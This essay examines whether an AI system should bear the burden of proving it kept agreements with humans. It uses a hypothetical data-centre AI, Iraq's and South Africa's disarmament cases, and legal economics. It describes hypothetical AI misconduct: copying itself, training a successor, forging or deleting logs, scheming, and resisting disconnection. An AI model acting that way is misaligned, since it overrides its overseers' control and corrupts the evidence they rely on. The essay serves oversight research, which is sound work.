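# Making an AI system prove that it keeps its agreements with humans

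## What it means to put the burden of proof on an AI system

An agreement between humans and an AI system needs a rule for when nobody can tell whether the AI system has kept it. Suppose a company lets an AI system that is more capable than its staff run several data centres. The system schedules computing jobs, manages the network and orders repairs. It must not copy itself to machines elsewhere or train a successor. If it does either, the company takes the data centres back. After a year the logs look clean, except that nine days of network records from one building are missing. The AI system attributes the gap to a failed storage array, which could be true.

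The humans could treat the system as compliant until they can show a violation, much as a criminal court treats a defendant. Or they could put the burden of proof on the system and treat it as in breach until it shows that it complied, as the UN Security Council treated Iraq over its weapons. Few authors have written directly about applying this stricter rule to an AI system, and most of the relevant arguments come from law, arms control, economics and computer science. Those arguments have to be applied to AI with some care, because a court or a weapons inspector seldom faces a party that can outthink it at nearly everything.

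### The terms, applied to the data centres

Lawyers use "burden of proof" loosely. FindLaw's dictionary entry *Burden Of Proof* covers both a duty to bring evidence and a duty to persuade, and notes that people sometimes also use it for the degree of persuasion required. These are separate choices in the data-centre agreement, so they need separate names.

The **burden of proof** is the rule that determines which party loses if the evidence does not settle the question. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* takes a similar definition from Black's Law Dictionary, in which the rule determines who loses if there is no evidence or the answer is "simply too difficult to find". If the AI system has the burden, it may lose the data centres because of the nine missing days. If the humans have it, they must show that something forbidden happened, in those days or at some other time.

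The **burden of producing evidence** is the duty to supply records, access or answers, regardless of who loses if the question stays open. The company could require the AI system to hand over every log and answer every question, and still agree to leave it in charge if the material proves nothing. Criminal law sometimes splits the two duties. In some places, an accused person who claims self-defence must first bring some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim.

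The **standard of proof** is how sure the judge of compliance must be before the party with the burden has met it. In *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, the philosopher Georgi Gardiner gives the usual figures as more than 50% for an ordinary civil claim, around 65–75% for "clear and convincing" evidence, and around 90–95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The **default verdict** is what the humans conclude, and do, when the evidence is inconclusive. The action matters as much as the conclusion. The humans could respond to the missing records by taking the data centres back for good, or by cutting their outside connections for a week while somebody inspects the storage array. The law requires less certainty for milder steps. In the United States, police need only "reasonable suspicion" to stop and search someone briefly, and Gardiner reports that this is usually put between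 10% and 50% certainty.

The AI system in this example is the **prover**, the party whose compliance is in question and who offers evidence of it. The humans, or those who act for them, are the **verifier**, the party that checks the evidence. The verifier makes a **false alarm** if it finds a breach when the prover complied, and a **missed violation** if it finds compliance when the prover did not comply.

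The law typically places the burden of proof on the party seeking relief, as the US Supreme Court did in *Schaffer v. Weast*, where parents challenged a school's plan for their disabled child. But in the data-centre agreement, which party seeks relief depends on the drafting. The company does if the AI system keeps the data centres until the company objects, whereas the AI system does if its authority lapses every year and it has to apply for renewal.

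### When the burden changes the outcome

Suppose the company's inspectors weigh the clean logs against the missing ones and estimate a 20% chance of a violation. If the agreement requires the AI system to get that chance below 1%, the inspectors find a breach, because the system has failed to do so. If the agreement instead requires the humans to show a chance above 50% before they act, the inspectors find no breach on the same evidence.

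The choice of rule matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. Both versions would have led to a finding of compliance if the inspectors had arrived at 0.3%, and of breach if they had arrived at 80%.

The example changes both the burden of proof and the standard of proof, and much of the effect comes from the standard. Suppose the AI system has the burden but only has to show that it more likely complied than not. If the chance of a violation is 20%, it meets that standard, because there is an 80% chance that it complied. With a standard of 50%, the burden matters only when the chance of a violation is exactly 50%. Now suppose the standard is 95% for whichever party has the burden. If that party is the AI system, the inspectors find a breach unless the chance of a violation is below 5%. If it is the company, they find a breach only when the chance is above 95%. Between 5% and 95%, the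 outcome depends on who has the burden. An argument about who should have to prove compliance is therefore incomplete without a standard for how sure the verifier has to be.

One way to choose the threshold is to ask what each mistake costs. Let *P* be the chance of a violation, given the evidence. A finding of breach has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) times the cost of a false alarm, and a finding of compliance has an expected cost of *P* times the cost of a missed violation. The finding of breach is the cheaper bet when

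*P* / (1 − *P*) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed violation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* sets out this calculation for trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The 1% rule for the data centres makes sense if missing a violation is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Given the inspectors' 20% probability of a violation, the company should take the data centres back if it thinks missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

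The formula is limited because it takes the evidence as given, when the rule also affects what evidence turns up. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an analysis of trial rules, treats the burden as a way to divide the work of presenting evidence, and points out that the side with the burden, whether plaintiff or defendant, loses if nobody presents any. An AI system that loses when records are missing therefore has a reason to keep a second copy of them.

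Some also dispute that a standard of proof is a number at all. Gardiner discusses a case in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nothing shows which one refused to join in. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet a court would not convict any of them on that figure alone. The same objection could be made to the inspectors' 20% if it is based only on how often other AI systems have broken such agreements, with no evidence about this one. The objection seems stronger against a permanent penalty than against a week's disconnection. Some threshold is still needed, because the company has to do something about the data centres either way.

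### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

Putting the burden of proof on an AI system means that the system itself has to show that it kept an agreement with humans. No agreement of this kind is publicly known to be in force. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes the nearest technical design, in which an AI agent must attach a mathematical proof to each action before the action can run. A small program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In the paper's running example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family under a contract that caps spending at 2,000 euros and requires any hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking.

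Under this design, the AI agent bears the burden of proof for each action, and actions are refused by default. False alarms do little harm, because the agent gets an error message and can try again. In the data centres, each new job or outside connection would need a proof that it neither sends the system's own files out nor trains a successor. Somebody would first have to define "successor" precisely enough for a machine to check, and Ciliberto and colleagues concede that writing a contract that captures what the parties mean is a substantial task. Their guarantee also assumes that the agent has no channel to the world except the tools the Airlock controls. That assumption would be harder to defend if the AI system managed the machines on which the Airlock runs. The design also governs only the agent's future actions inside the Airlock, so it cannot establish what happened in the nine missing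 days.

Others have proposed deals in which humans pay AI systems to behave well. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) considers systems that might have their own goals but lack a decisive advantage over humans. Humans would pay later, once they had verified compliance, but the post lists how to verify it as an open problem. Experiments so far have sought behaviour that is easier to check. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish of the developer Anthropic offered the model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks, with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that the model accepted more than 75% of the time and that the researchers did donate $4,000. Humans can see an objection as soon as the model makes it, but a promise to refrain from something is much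 harder to check. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, humans could probably verify a promise not to seize power only in retrospect, unless they first gained much better control over the system. A system's promise not to copy itself or train a successor looks similarly hard to check.

A different arrangement has the developer prove that its system is safe, usually with a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer makes the case about a product, often before anyone uses it, and a court or regulator can hold the developer to its claims. The evidence can also help with the data centres. Tests showing that the system cannot copy itself would do much to settle half the question. But the developer may be honestly mistaken about its own system.

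*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that whoever controls the logging of an AI agent's actions must preserve tamper-evident records, and that missing or self-serving logs can justify shifting the burden of proof onto that party. The proposal concerns the liability of developers and the companies that deploy agents. If the same reasoning applied to an AI system that keeps its own logs, and nine days of them were missing, the system could have to prove that it kept its agreements during those days.

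Finally, states may have to prove to one another that they obey a treaty about AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say this requires checking that the large-scale computing a state declares is what the state claims, and that the state has declared all of it. They describe six largely independent ways to do so, from security features inside AI chips and devices that tap the network to whistleblowers, interviews and spying. Some of this writing puts a heavy burden on the state under suspicion. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which a state expects retaliation unless it complies and also provides verification that it does.

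The AI system is not a party to any of that. Even *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes that states deploy agents built to refuse orders that would breach a treaty, does not treat those agents as having legal duties. Still, the same instruments could provide evidence about the data-centre agreement. For example, a network tap that the AI system cannot alter might show whether a large training run took place.

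### Why a more capable prover makes the question harder

The AI system usually knows more than its verifier about what it did, but its knowledge has limits. One system may run as thousands of separate instances, and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses systems that act as if they had different goals in different contexts. An instance that honestly reports "no copies" could be wrong about the others. The humans still know less. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* imagines a laboratory in March 2028 that has automated its software engineering. Its safety team has no idea whether the model doing the work is scheming, which means pursuing its own goals while pretending to share theirs. That team would struggle to defend 20%, or any other figure.

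Concealment may also be easier for an AI system than for a state. Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues list rely on people, and the paper warns that the success of whistleblowing and interviews depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are or how well they lie. A government that hides a data centre needs engineers, guards and electricians, any of whom might talk, while an AI system that copies itself through a network it already manages may not need any human help.

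The system may also be able to forge evidence. In the example, it writes the logs the inspectors rely on, and it may have a good idea of which forgeries would go undetected. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that an AI skilled enough in AI research to tell when humans are deceiving it would presumably also know which of its work humans can check. The missing nine days are therefore hard to interpret. A careless violator might have deleted the records, but a very capable one would probably have replaced them with plausible ones.

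All of this makes it harder for the humans to prove a violation, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on the AI system. But it also makes it harder for the AI system to prove compliance, even if it has behaved perfectly, because it could have faked its best evidence.

The AI system also has reason to doubt the humans. It may need an **assurance**, a believable promise that a party which complies will not be punished anyway. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that humans may find this promise hard to make because they have so much control over an AI's situation that the AI cannot easily tell an honest offer from a trick. If the system expects to lose the data centres whatever the records show, it has little reason to open the records.

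## Iraq and South Africa: two states told to prove their disarmament

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. A trade embargo would stay in force until Iraq satisfied the Council that it had done so. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in the first year, but it never convinced the Council that it had disarmed. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded a country that no longer had the stockpiles they were looking for. South Africa also dismantled its nuclear weapons in secret at around the same time as Iraq, but inspectors came to believe that it had disarmed.

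The Iraqi case shows what can happen when a party has to prove its own innocence. The evidence is unusually good because US forces later captured recordings of President Saddam Hussein's private meetings.

### How the Council put the burden of proof on Iraq

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres and its nuclear-weapons material. Iraq had to let others destroy, remove or disable all of it "under international supervision". A new UN body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, would handle the nuclear programme.

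The rule for ending sanctions put the burden of proof on Iraq. The ban on buying Iraqi goods would lapse only upon "Council agreement that Iraq has completed all actions contemplated" in the disarmament paragraphs. Any of the five permanent members could veto a decision, so one unconvinced government could keep the sanctions in place. With the same inspectors and evidence, the Council could instead have let sanctions expire after a year unless members voted to renew them. The governments that suspected Iraq would then have had to persuade the others.

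The resolution did not say how sure the members had to be that Iraq had finished disarming, and they later disagreed about this. In the chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the political scientist Reid Pauly describes how the United States and Britain insisted on verified, complete disarmament, while France and Russia wanted to lift the sanctions gradually in return for partial compliance.

Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998, and they left in December, just before American and British air strikes. A year later the Council tried a milder test in *Resolution 1284* (1999), which replaced UNSCOM with a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC. The Council intended to suspend most of the sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq "cooperated in all respects" for 120 days once a new monitoring system was running. The suspension would end on the fifth working day after the head of UNMOVIC or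 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iraq was not cooperating, unless the Council decided otherwise.

Inspectors can observe whether a government cooperates much more easily than they can establish that its last weapon is gone, so Iraq had a better chance of passing this test. The Council also promised that its demands for each task would be "clearly defined and precise". But as the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* pointed out, the Council left the meaning of "cooperated in all respects" for later discussion. No member voted against the resolution, but four abstained, including China, France and Russia, three of the five permanent members (United Nations, 1999). Iraq kept the inspectors out for almost three more years.

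By the time Iraq let inspectors back in, the United States was threatening to invade. In *Resolution 1441* (2002), the UN Security Council decided unanimously that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" and gave it "a final opportunity to comply". The Council gave Iraq thirty days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete" declaration of its programmes. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would count as a further breach.

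Iraq therefore started out in breach and had to show that it no longer was. The Council's members agreed on that, but not on who would judge the proof or what would follow if it fell short. The Council warned of "serious consequences" and said it would meet to consider any report of non-compliance. When it adopted the text, according to the United Nations record of the meeting, the US representative said that nothing in it stopped a state from acting to defend itself or to enforce UN resolutions.

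### What Hans Blix asked Iraq to produce

Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat and former head of the IAEA, led UNMOVIC. In late November 2002 he briefed the Council on his first talks in Baghdad, where officials still maintained that Iraq had no banned programmes. He said they would need to support that position with "convincing documentary or other evidence", as Dawn's *Blix asks Iraq for convincing evidence* reported. Afterwards he told journalists that making mustard gas is not quite like making marmalade and that anyone who makes chemical weapons can be expected to keep track of them. To be believed, Iraq should produce "either the weapons, if they remain, or better accounts", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Bears Burden of Proof*. He said this duty fell on Iraq because it had the budgets, the archives and the reports of the individuals involved, as RFE/RL quoted him, and the inspectors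 did not.

The Los Angeles Times listed some of what UNSCOM could not account for when it left in 1998: 360 tons of chemical agents, 30,000 munitions for delivering them, 7,000 litres of anthrax and an unstated amount of the nerve agent VX. This was a journalist's summary and may be imprecise. Blix (2003) said in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that a document Iraq had handed over suggested that some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for.

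Inspectors calculated quantities like these by taking what Iraq had produced and subtracting what it had used in its war with Iran and what it had destroyed. They then asked what had happened to the rest. Many of the numbers came from Iraq. A gap could mean that Iraq was hiding weapons or that someone had miscounted. Iraqi units buried some munitions in a hurry at the end of the Gulf War and did not record all of them, so part of the gap probably came from poor record-keeping.

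The Los Angeles Times reported that the inspectors would assume Iraq had banned weapons unless it could prove otherwise. Blix's own statements were more careful about what to conclude from such a gap. He said of the 1,000 tonnes, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but added that nobody could exclude it either. In June 2003, he said in Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* that if Iraq failed to produce the evidence, nobody could be confident that the weapons were gone, so there was no ground for lifting the sanctions.

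On this view, the default verdict was that sanctions and inspections should continue, without a finding that Iraq had the weapons. The US government went further. When Iraq's December 2002 declaration contained little new information, Secretary of State Colin Powell said that its gaps amounted to "another material breach", according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. Blix and Powell agreed that Iraq had the burden of proof but disagreed about what its failure to meet that burden justified. Similarly, a company could refuse to renew an AI system's authority because of the nine missing days in the data centres without concluding that the system had copied itself.

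It was also hard to keep the burden of proof on Iraq. US intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and Blix was reluctant to press Iraq about them on the basis of secret reports. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, records a worry in February 2003 that this "appeared to put the onus on the US/UK" to prove that the laboratories existed. The worry was understandable, but Blix also had reason to be reluctant. If an accuser can allege anything using evidence it will not share, the prover may have to disprove an endless series of claims.

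### Why a mostly true denial failed

Iraq told the inspectors, largely truthfully, that it had destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed producing chemical munitions.

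But Iraq had made its denial almost impossible to check. Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the overseer of the weapons programmes, successfully argued in 1991 that Iraq should declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew about. Iraq then destroyed most of the undeclared items without inviting the inspectors to watch, as well as the records that could have confirmed the destruction. Pauly quotes a 2004 CIA review, which concluded that this left Iraq "unable to provide convincing proof" when it later tried to demonstrate compliance.

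Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's programme to enrich uranium in centrifuges, had to conceal the purpose of its laboratory at Rashdiya. He stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium. Iraq also hid papers that would have supported its own case. They showed that it had used up or destroyed the propellant for its Scud missiles, but they would also have revealed that it had once made its own oxidiser for the fuel.

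These lies came out in stages. Iraq denied until 1995 that it had ever had a biological weapons programme. In July of that year it admitted to one but denied having put the agents into weapons. In August Kamil fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors about biological warheads, a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb and a secret procurement network in Europe. To pre-empt his disclosures, Iraqi officials hurriedly packed boxes of documents, microfiches and videotapes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm, and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there.

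The CIA later judged that this was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that Iraq's major concealment operations ended in 1995. But at the time, the documents showed that earlier "full" declarations had been false, and according to the CIA review they strengthened the Western view that Iraq was "a successful and efficient deceiver". A prover that admits to an old lie gives the verifier true information, but also a reason to doubt its later statements. For Iraq, the loss of credibility seems to have outweighed the gain from disclosure.

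### What the inspectors found in the winter of 2002–03

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. Eleven weeks later, Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites, all without notice and almost always with prompt access. He had seen no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew in advance where inspectors were going. The inspectors had collected more than 200 chemical and more than 100 biological samples, and the results so far matched Iraq's declarations. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, according to a UN press release published by the news site Scoop.

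The inspectors found no banned chemical or biological stockpile, only a few empty chemical munitions that Iraq should have declared. Experts also concluded that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, violated the 150-kilometre limit on range. Before the war interrupted the work, UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of 50 of the 75 missiles that Iraq said it had deployed.

None of this did much to settle what had happened to the old stocks. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, reported after the invasion that neither inspections nor Iraqi explanations had shortened the long list of items unaccounted for. An inspector can learn something about a factory by visiting it and finding it empty, but the visit cannot establish how much anthrax somebody poured into the ground twelve years earlier.

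Iraq did try to answer that question in the last weeks. It suggested technical methods for estimating how much anthrax and how much of two VX ingredients it had destroyed, but UNMOVIC's experts were not very hopeful that anybody could still measure the amounts. It also set up a commission to search the country for documents, and supplied the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. The names might have been the most useful, because witnesses can describe what the paperwork no longer shows. But the inspectors had time to interview only a handful of the people involved. They also questioned how freely anyone could speak under Saddam's government, and most of those they asked would not talk without an official or a tape recorder in the room.

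Blix accepted that Iraq might find it hard to provide the evidence in some cases, but he still said that "it is not the task of the inspectors to find it". This applied the burden of proof consistently, and it meant that Iraq could fail even if it was telling the truth.

Blix wanted to make it clearer what Iraq had to do to pass. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he drafted a resolution in mid-February that asked the inspectors to list the key unresolved points by 1 March and say what Iraq should do about each one. The inspectors would report by a set date on whether Iraq had done it, and the Council would then decide whether to end inspections and consider other measures. The Council never adopted the plan.

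### Why Iraq did not come clean sooner

If the weapons were gone, why did Saddam put up with twelve years of sanctions and then a war? Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders could not work out how much to reveal. Each new admission made the Council less likely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. The leaders also had trouble controlling their officials. As Pauly summarises her account, subordinates feared that a new disclosure would anger an unpredictable Saddam, even if he had authorised it. They might therefore withhold information even when ordered to tell the inspectors everything.

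Pauly accepts much of this but thinks it puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. His own explanation is that Saddam came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Much of his evidence comes from the captured recordings of Saddam talking to his own advisers, which are better evidence of what Saddam believed than his public speeches.

In August 1991, Saddam complained in one of these meetings that he had given the Americans "everything: the missiles, and the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons" and had received nothing in return. He seems to have counted the secret destruction as a concession, although the Americans had no way of seeing it. In early 1995, when the inspectors reopened missile questions that he thought were settled, he compared it to closing a file and then looking for its key. In the following years he repeatedly told his advisers that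 Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In 1998, shortly before ending cooperation, he worried that his own colleagues might think he was still hiding weapons, and he told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

US officials gave him grounds for this belief. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in March 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made it official US policy to remove Saddam's government. Rolf Ekéus, the first head of UNSCOM, later said that his biggest problem was persuading the Iraqis to cooperate, because American leaders could not lift the sanctions for political reasons.

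The recordings are persuasive about what Saddam thought in the later 1990s, but they explain less about 1991. Iraq began hiding things that spring, before anyone could know how the Council would treat an honest declaration. Pauly himself reports that Saddam first ordered the centrifuge programme to restart and briefly wanted to keep the option of rebuilding what he had destroyed. So at least some of the original concealment looks like ordinary cheating. The belief that honesty would not be rewarded may better explain why Iraq found it so hard to stop. Pauly also concedes that his theory does not explain why Saddam let the inspectors back in at the end of 2002, when he had even less reason to expect relief.

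A popular explanation after the invasion was that Saddam wanted Iran, Israel or rebels at home to think he might still have the weapons. In the interview with Arms Control Today, Blix considered a similar idea, that Iraq might have enjoyed a "deliberate ambiguity", but it seemed peculiar to him to keep that up until a foreign army occupied the country. He also wondered if pride had made the Iraqis resist any intrusion beyond what the resolutions strictly required.

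Pauly finds no new evidence that Saddam was bluffing. In the discussions he cites, Saddam's advisers worried about what the inspectors already knew and how the Council would react to further revelations. Iraq's disclosures also fit that worry, since it tended to admit things once it thought its accusers already knew about them, as it did after Kamil's defection. This does not rule out the bluff, because a government could admit to its old programmes and still be glad if Iran wondered whether it had current ones. But fear of punishment explains more of what Iraq did.

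### Whether Washington would have accepted any proof

Pauly concludes that by 2002 Saddam could probably have done nothing to avoid an invasion. In March 2002 President George W. Bush reportedly told senators that the United States was taking Saddam out. That July his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told the diplomat Richard Haass that the president had made up his mind. Days before the war, the US government demanded that Saddam leave Iraq, but Bush said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left.

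Some evidence points the other way. In February 2002 Bush speculated that Saddam might change if he thought the United States would overthrow him. In January 2003 Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz still said publicly that a serious enough threat might work. The historian Melvyn Leffler, whom Pauly cites, argues that the administration never decided whether its priority was to remove Saddam or to remove his weapons. If so, the administration itself may not have known what proof it would have accepted.

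The answer probably also depends on the year. Blix told the Council in February 2003 that if Iraq had cooperated properly in 1991, disarmament could have been quick and Iraq could have avoided a decade of sanctions. He thought it could still be quick if Iraq cooperated at once. His first claim is easier to believe than his second. In 1991 Iraq still had weapons that inspectors could have watched it destroy, and the United States had not yet made regime change its declared policy. By 2003 much of the physical evidence and most of the goodwill were gone. Even in the early years, though, Iraq had no firm assurance that cooperation would end the sanctions, since the United States could block any decision to lift them.

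### Why South Africa was believed

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and had dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. No inspectors had watched the dismantling. IAEA inspectors had been checking the country's declared nuclear material since it joined the treaty. After the announcement they also examined the history of the weapons programme and found nothing to contradict de Klerk's account.

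Blix led the IAEA at the time. Ten years later, about five weeks before the war started, he cited South Africa as an example, telling the Council that it had gained the world's confidence through "wholehearted cooperation over two years with IAEA inspectors". A South African delegation was in Baghdad that month to explain how the country had done this, and Iraq agreed to receive a group of South African experts for further talks.

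South Africa had shredded much of the paperwork on how it designed its weapons, but it kept the operating records of the plant that had enriched its uranium. Inspectors could use these records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant had produced and compare the total with what South Africa had declared. Bombs of the kind South Africa built require that uranium, so accounting for it did much to account for the weapons. There is no equally good test for a biological weapons programme, which can start again from a small culture.

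Iraq came closer to South Africa's result in the nuclear field than its overall record suggests. By 1998 the IAEA's leaders did not think Iraq could revive its nuclear programme for a very long time, although they could not rule out leftover items such as centrifuge prototypes. Britain apparently wanted to close the nuclear file, but the United States refused. The two countries' results therefore differed partly because of what each had to account for and who was judging it.

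The two governments also treated the inspectors differently. South Africa let them visit places it had not declared and talk to people who had run the programme. Iraq spent much of the 1990s obstructing them. In September 1991 it tried to stop a team from leaving a facility with documents about its nuclear weapons work, which led to a standoff in the parking lot. By early 2003 Iraq was giving inspectors much better access to buildings, but their access to people was still much more limited.

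South Africa had better reasons to be honest than Iraq did. De Klerk's government was negotiating an end to apartheid and wanted other countries to accept it again, and a credible disclosure would help. Most of the sanctions against South Africa concerned apartheid, so their removal did not depend on the inspectors' findings. The Security Council had made disarmament a condition of a ceasefire for Iraq but not for South Africa. Saddam had reason to fear that a full account of his old programmes would bring more sanctions or an attack.

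Inspectors also had different past experiences with each country when they judged it. South Africa declared its uranium in 1991 without saying what it had been for, but volunteered the answer almost two years later. Iraq had repeatedly given inspectors declarations that they then found to be false. Some inspectors became confrontational in response, and Blix told his own team that they were not there to humiliate, harass or provoke the Iraqis. Because the two cases differ in records, access, motive and history, comparing them cannot show how much each factor mattered, and it would be wrong to attribute South Africa's success to the inspectors' better manners.

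### Where the comparison with an AI system breaks down

Iraq's worst difficulty was that it had to prove something about the past after destroying the evidence. An agreement with an AI system could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring witnesses from the start. Before UNMOVIC entered Iraq, Blix and the head of the IAEA set out practical terms in a letter that the Council attached to *Resolution 1441*. One term barred Iraq from destroying banned material, equipment or records unless inspectors were present. If the Council had been able to enforce that rule in 1991, Iraq might have had the proof it later needed. The company in the data-centre example could likewise forbid the AI system to delete logs, or any copy of itself that is found, without a human witness. The rule would be less useful if the system could delete things without anyone noticing.

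Iraq also had to rely on many people to keep its secrets. Kamil defected, and inspectors found documents on laser enrichment of uranium in a private home. An AI system that needed no human accomplices would give its verifiers fewer chances to discover its secrets in these ways.

We know today that Iraq's denial was mostly true only because an occupying army controlled the country, read its files and questioned its scientists. Humans who take the data centres back from an AI system might have nothing comparable to search, so they could raise a false alarm and never find out that it was false.

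The largest difference between Iraq and an AI system is in power. Saddam knew far more about his weapons than the Security Council did, but he was much weaker than the countries accusing him. They could embargo his oil, bomb his factories and finally remove him, so they could always act on a finding of breach. An AI system that is more capable than its verifiers might know more than they do and also be able to resist or evade their actions. If the company's engineers cannot disconnect the data centres without the system's help, they have no way to take them back even after declaring the system in breach.

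## The case for making the AI system prove its compliance

Iraq could not prove a denial that was mostly true, which is a good reason to be wary of making a suspected party prove its innocence. The case for requiring this of an AI system starts with the system having most of the evidence. It also depends on what humans can infer when the system withholds that evidence, and on how much worse it would be to miss a violation than to accuse an honest system. Economists and lawyers developed these arguments mostly for lawsuits, sales and licences, so applying them to the data centres goes beyond what they claimed.

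### Who can produce the evidence most cheaply

The AI system scheduled every job in the data centres and managed every connection, so it may know at once which files would settle a question. The company's staff would have to search all of them. Courts often take this kind of difference into account. Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Evidence* (2018), a legal textbook, lists possession of the evidence as one of three main considerations in allocating burdens, along with policy and probabilities. It quotes an ordinary rule of fairness that a litigant does not have to establish "facts peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary".

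Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier give several examples in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*. When the US tax authority claims unpaid income tax in the tax court, the taxpayer has to produce the evidence, because taxpayers know more about their own finances. If goods are damaged while in someone else's care, courts presume that person was careless. A debtor who claims to have paid must show it, since it is easy to produce a receipt and hard to prove that no payment took place.

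In their model, making the AI system prove its compliance can save money. Both sides know what the evidence would show, and only the side with the burden of proof ever produces it, and only when it helps that side. Humans with the burden therefore pay to show a violation only when there was one, while an AI system with the burden pays to show compliance only when it complied. Which rule is cheaper depends on how often the system complies and what each side's evidence costs.

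Suppose the chance of a violation is 10%. Proving a violation would cost the company $1 million, and proving compliance would cost the AI system $20,000. The average cost per inspection is then $100,000 if the company has the burden of proof and $18,000 if the system does. If the chance of a violation is only 1%, the averages are $10,000 and $19,800. Giving the company the burden is then cheaper, because a system that nearly always complies would have to prove its compliance at almost every inspection.

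Hay and Spier use this to explain why plaintiffs normally have to bring the evidence, since most people obey the law most of the time. In one of their examples, where 90% of people comply and the plaintiff's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's, the plaintiff should still bring the evidence unless the first signs of trouble are more than six times as likely after a violation as after compliance. So the access argument is strongest when the humans' costs are many times higher than the system's, or when something suspicious has already happened. The nine missing days of network records might count as suspicious, depending on how often storage arrays fail by themselves.

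The company could check compliance itself by demanding the AI system's files, as parties to a lawsuit can. But as Hay and Spier point out, a plaintiff who does not trust the defendant will not believe that a particular file is useless, and may pay to search it anyway. The company would face the same problem with every log the AI system described as irrelevant.

In this report's terms, Hay and Spier's "burden of proof" is the burden of producing evidence. Their argument supports requiring the AI system to hand over records and explain them. It does not settle who should lose if the records prove nothing, and they treat the standard of proof as a separate choice.

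One result favours giving the burden of proof to the humans. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats lawsuits as a way to influence what people do before they get to court. He finds that a dispute about one party's conduct affects that conduct most when the other party has the burden. Hay and Spier, by contrast, find that under their simplifying assumptions the choice makes no difference to behaviour, because the court reaches the right answer either way. If Sanchirico is right, humans who mainly want to deter violations have a reason to take on the burden themselves. His result matters less for a violation that would put the AI system beyond punishment, because the humans have to prevent such a violation or catch it early.

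### How silence becomes evidence

Suppose a videotape shows beyond dispute whether a defendant was careless, both sides have a copy, and everyone expects the defendant to lose if nobody plays it. If nobody plays the tape, the court should conclude that the defendant was careless, because a careful defendant would have played it. Hay and Spier use this example to show that the inference holds whether the standard of proof is 1% or 99%.

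Economists had already extended the idea to cases with many degrees of guilt, in a result now known as "unravelling". Suppose the AI system has made zero, one, two or three forbidden copies of itself, each equally likely. It has records of the number, which it can disclose or withhold but cannot falsify. The humans take away computing capacity in proportion to the number of copies they expect, so the system loses less capacity when they expect fewer.

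If the system stayed silent however many copies it had, the humans would learn nothing from its silence and would expect 1.5 copies on average. But a system with no copies would do better by disclosing its records. Knowing this, the humans would conclude that a silent system has at least one copy, and their estimate would rise to two. A system with one copy would then also do better by disclosing. The same reasoning repeats until only a system with the most copies has no reason to disclose.

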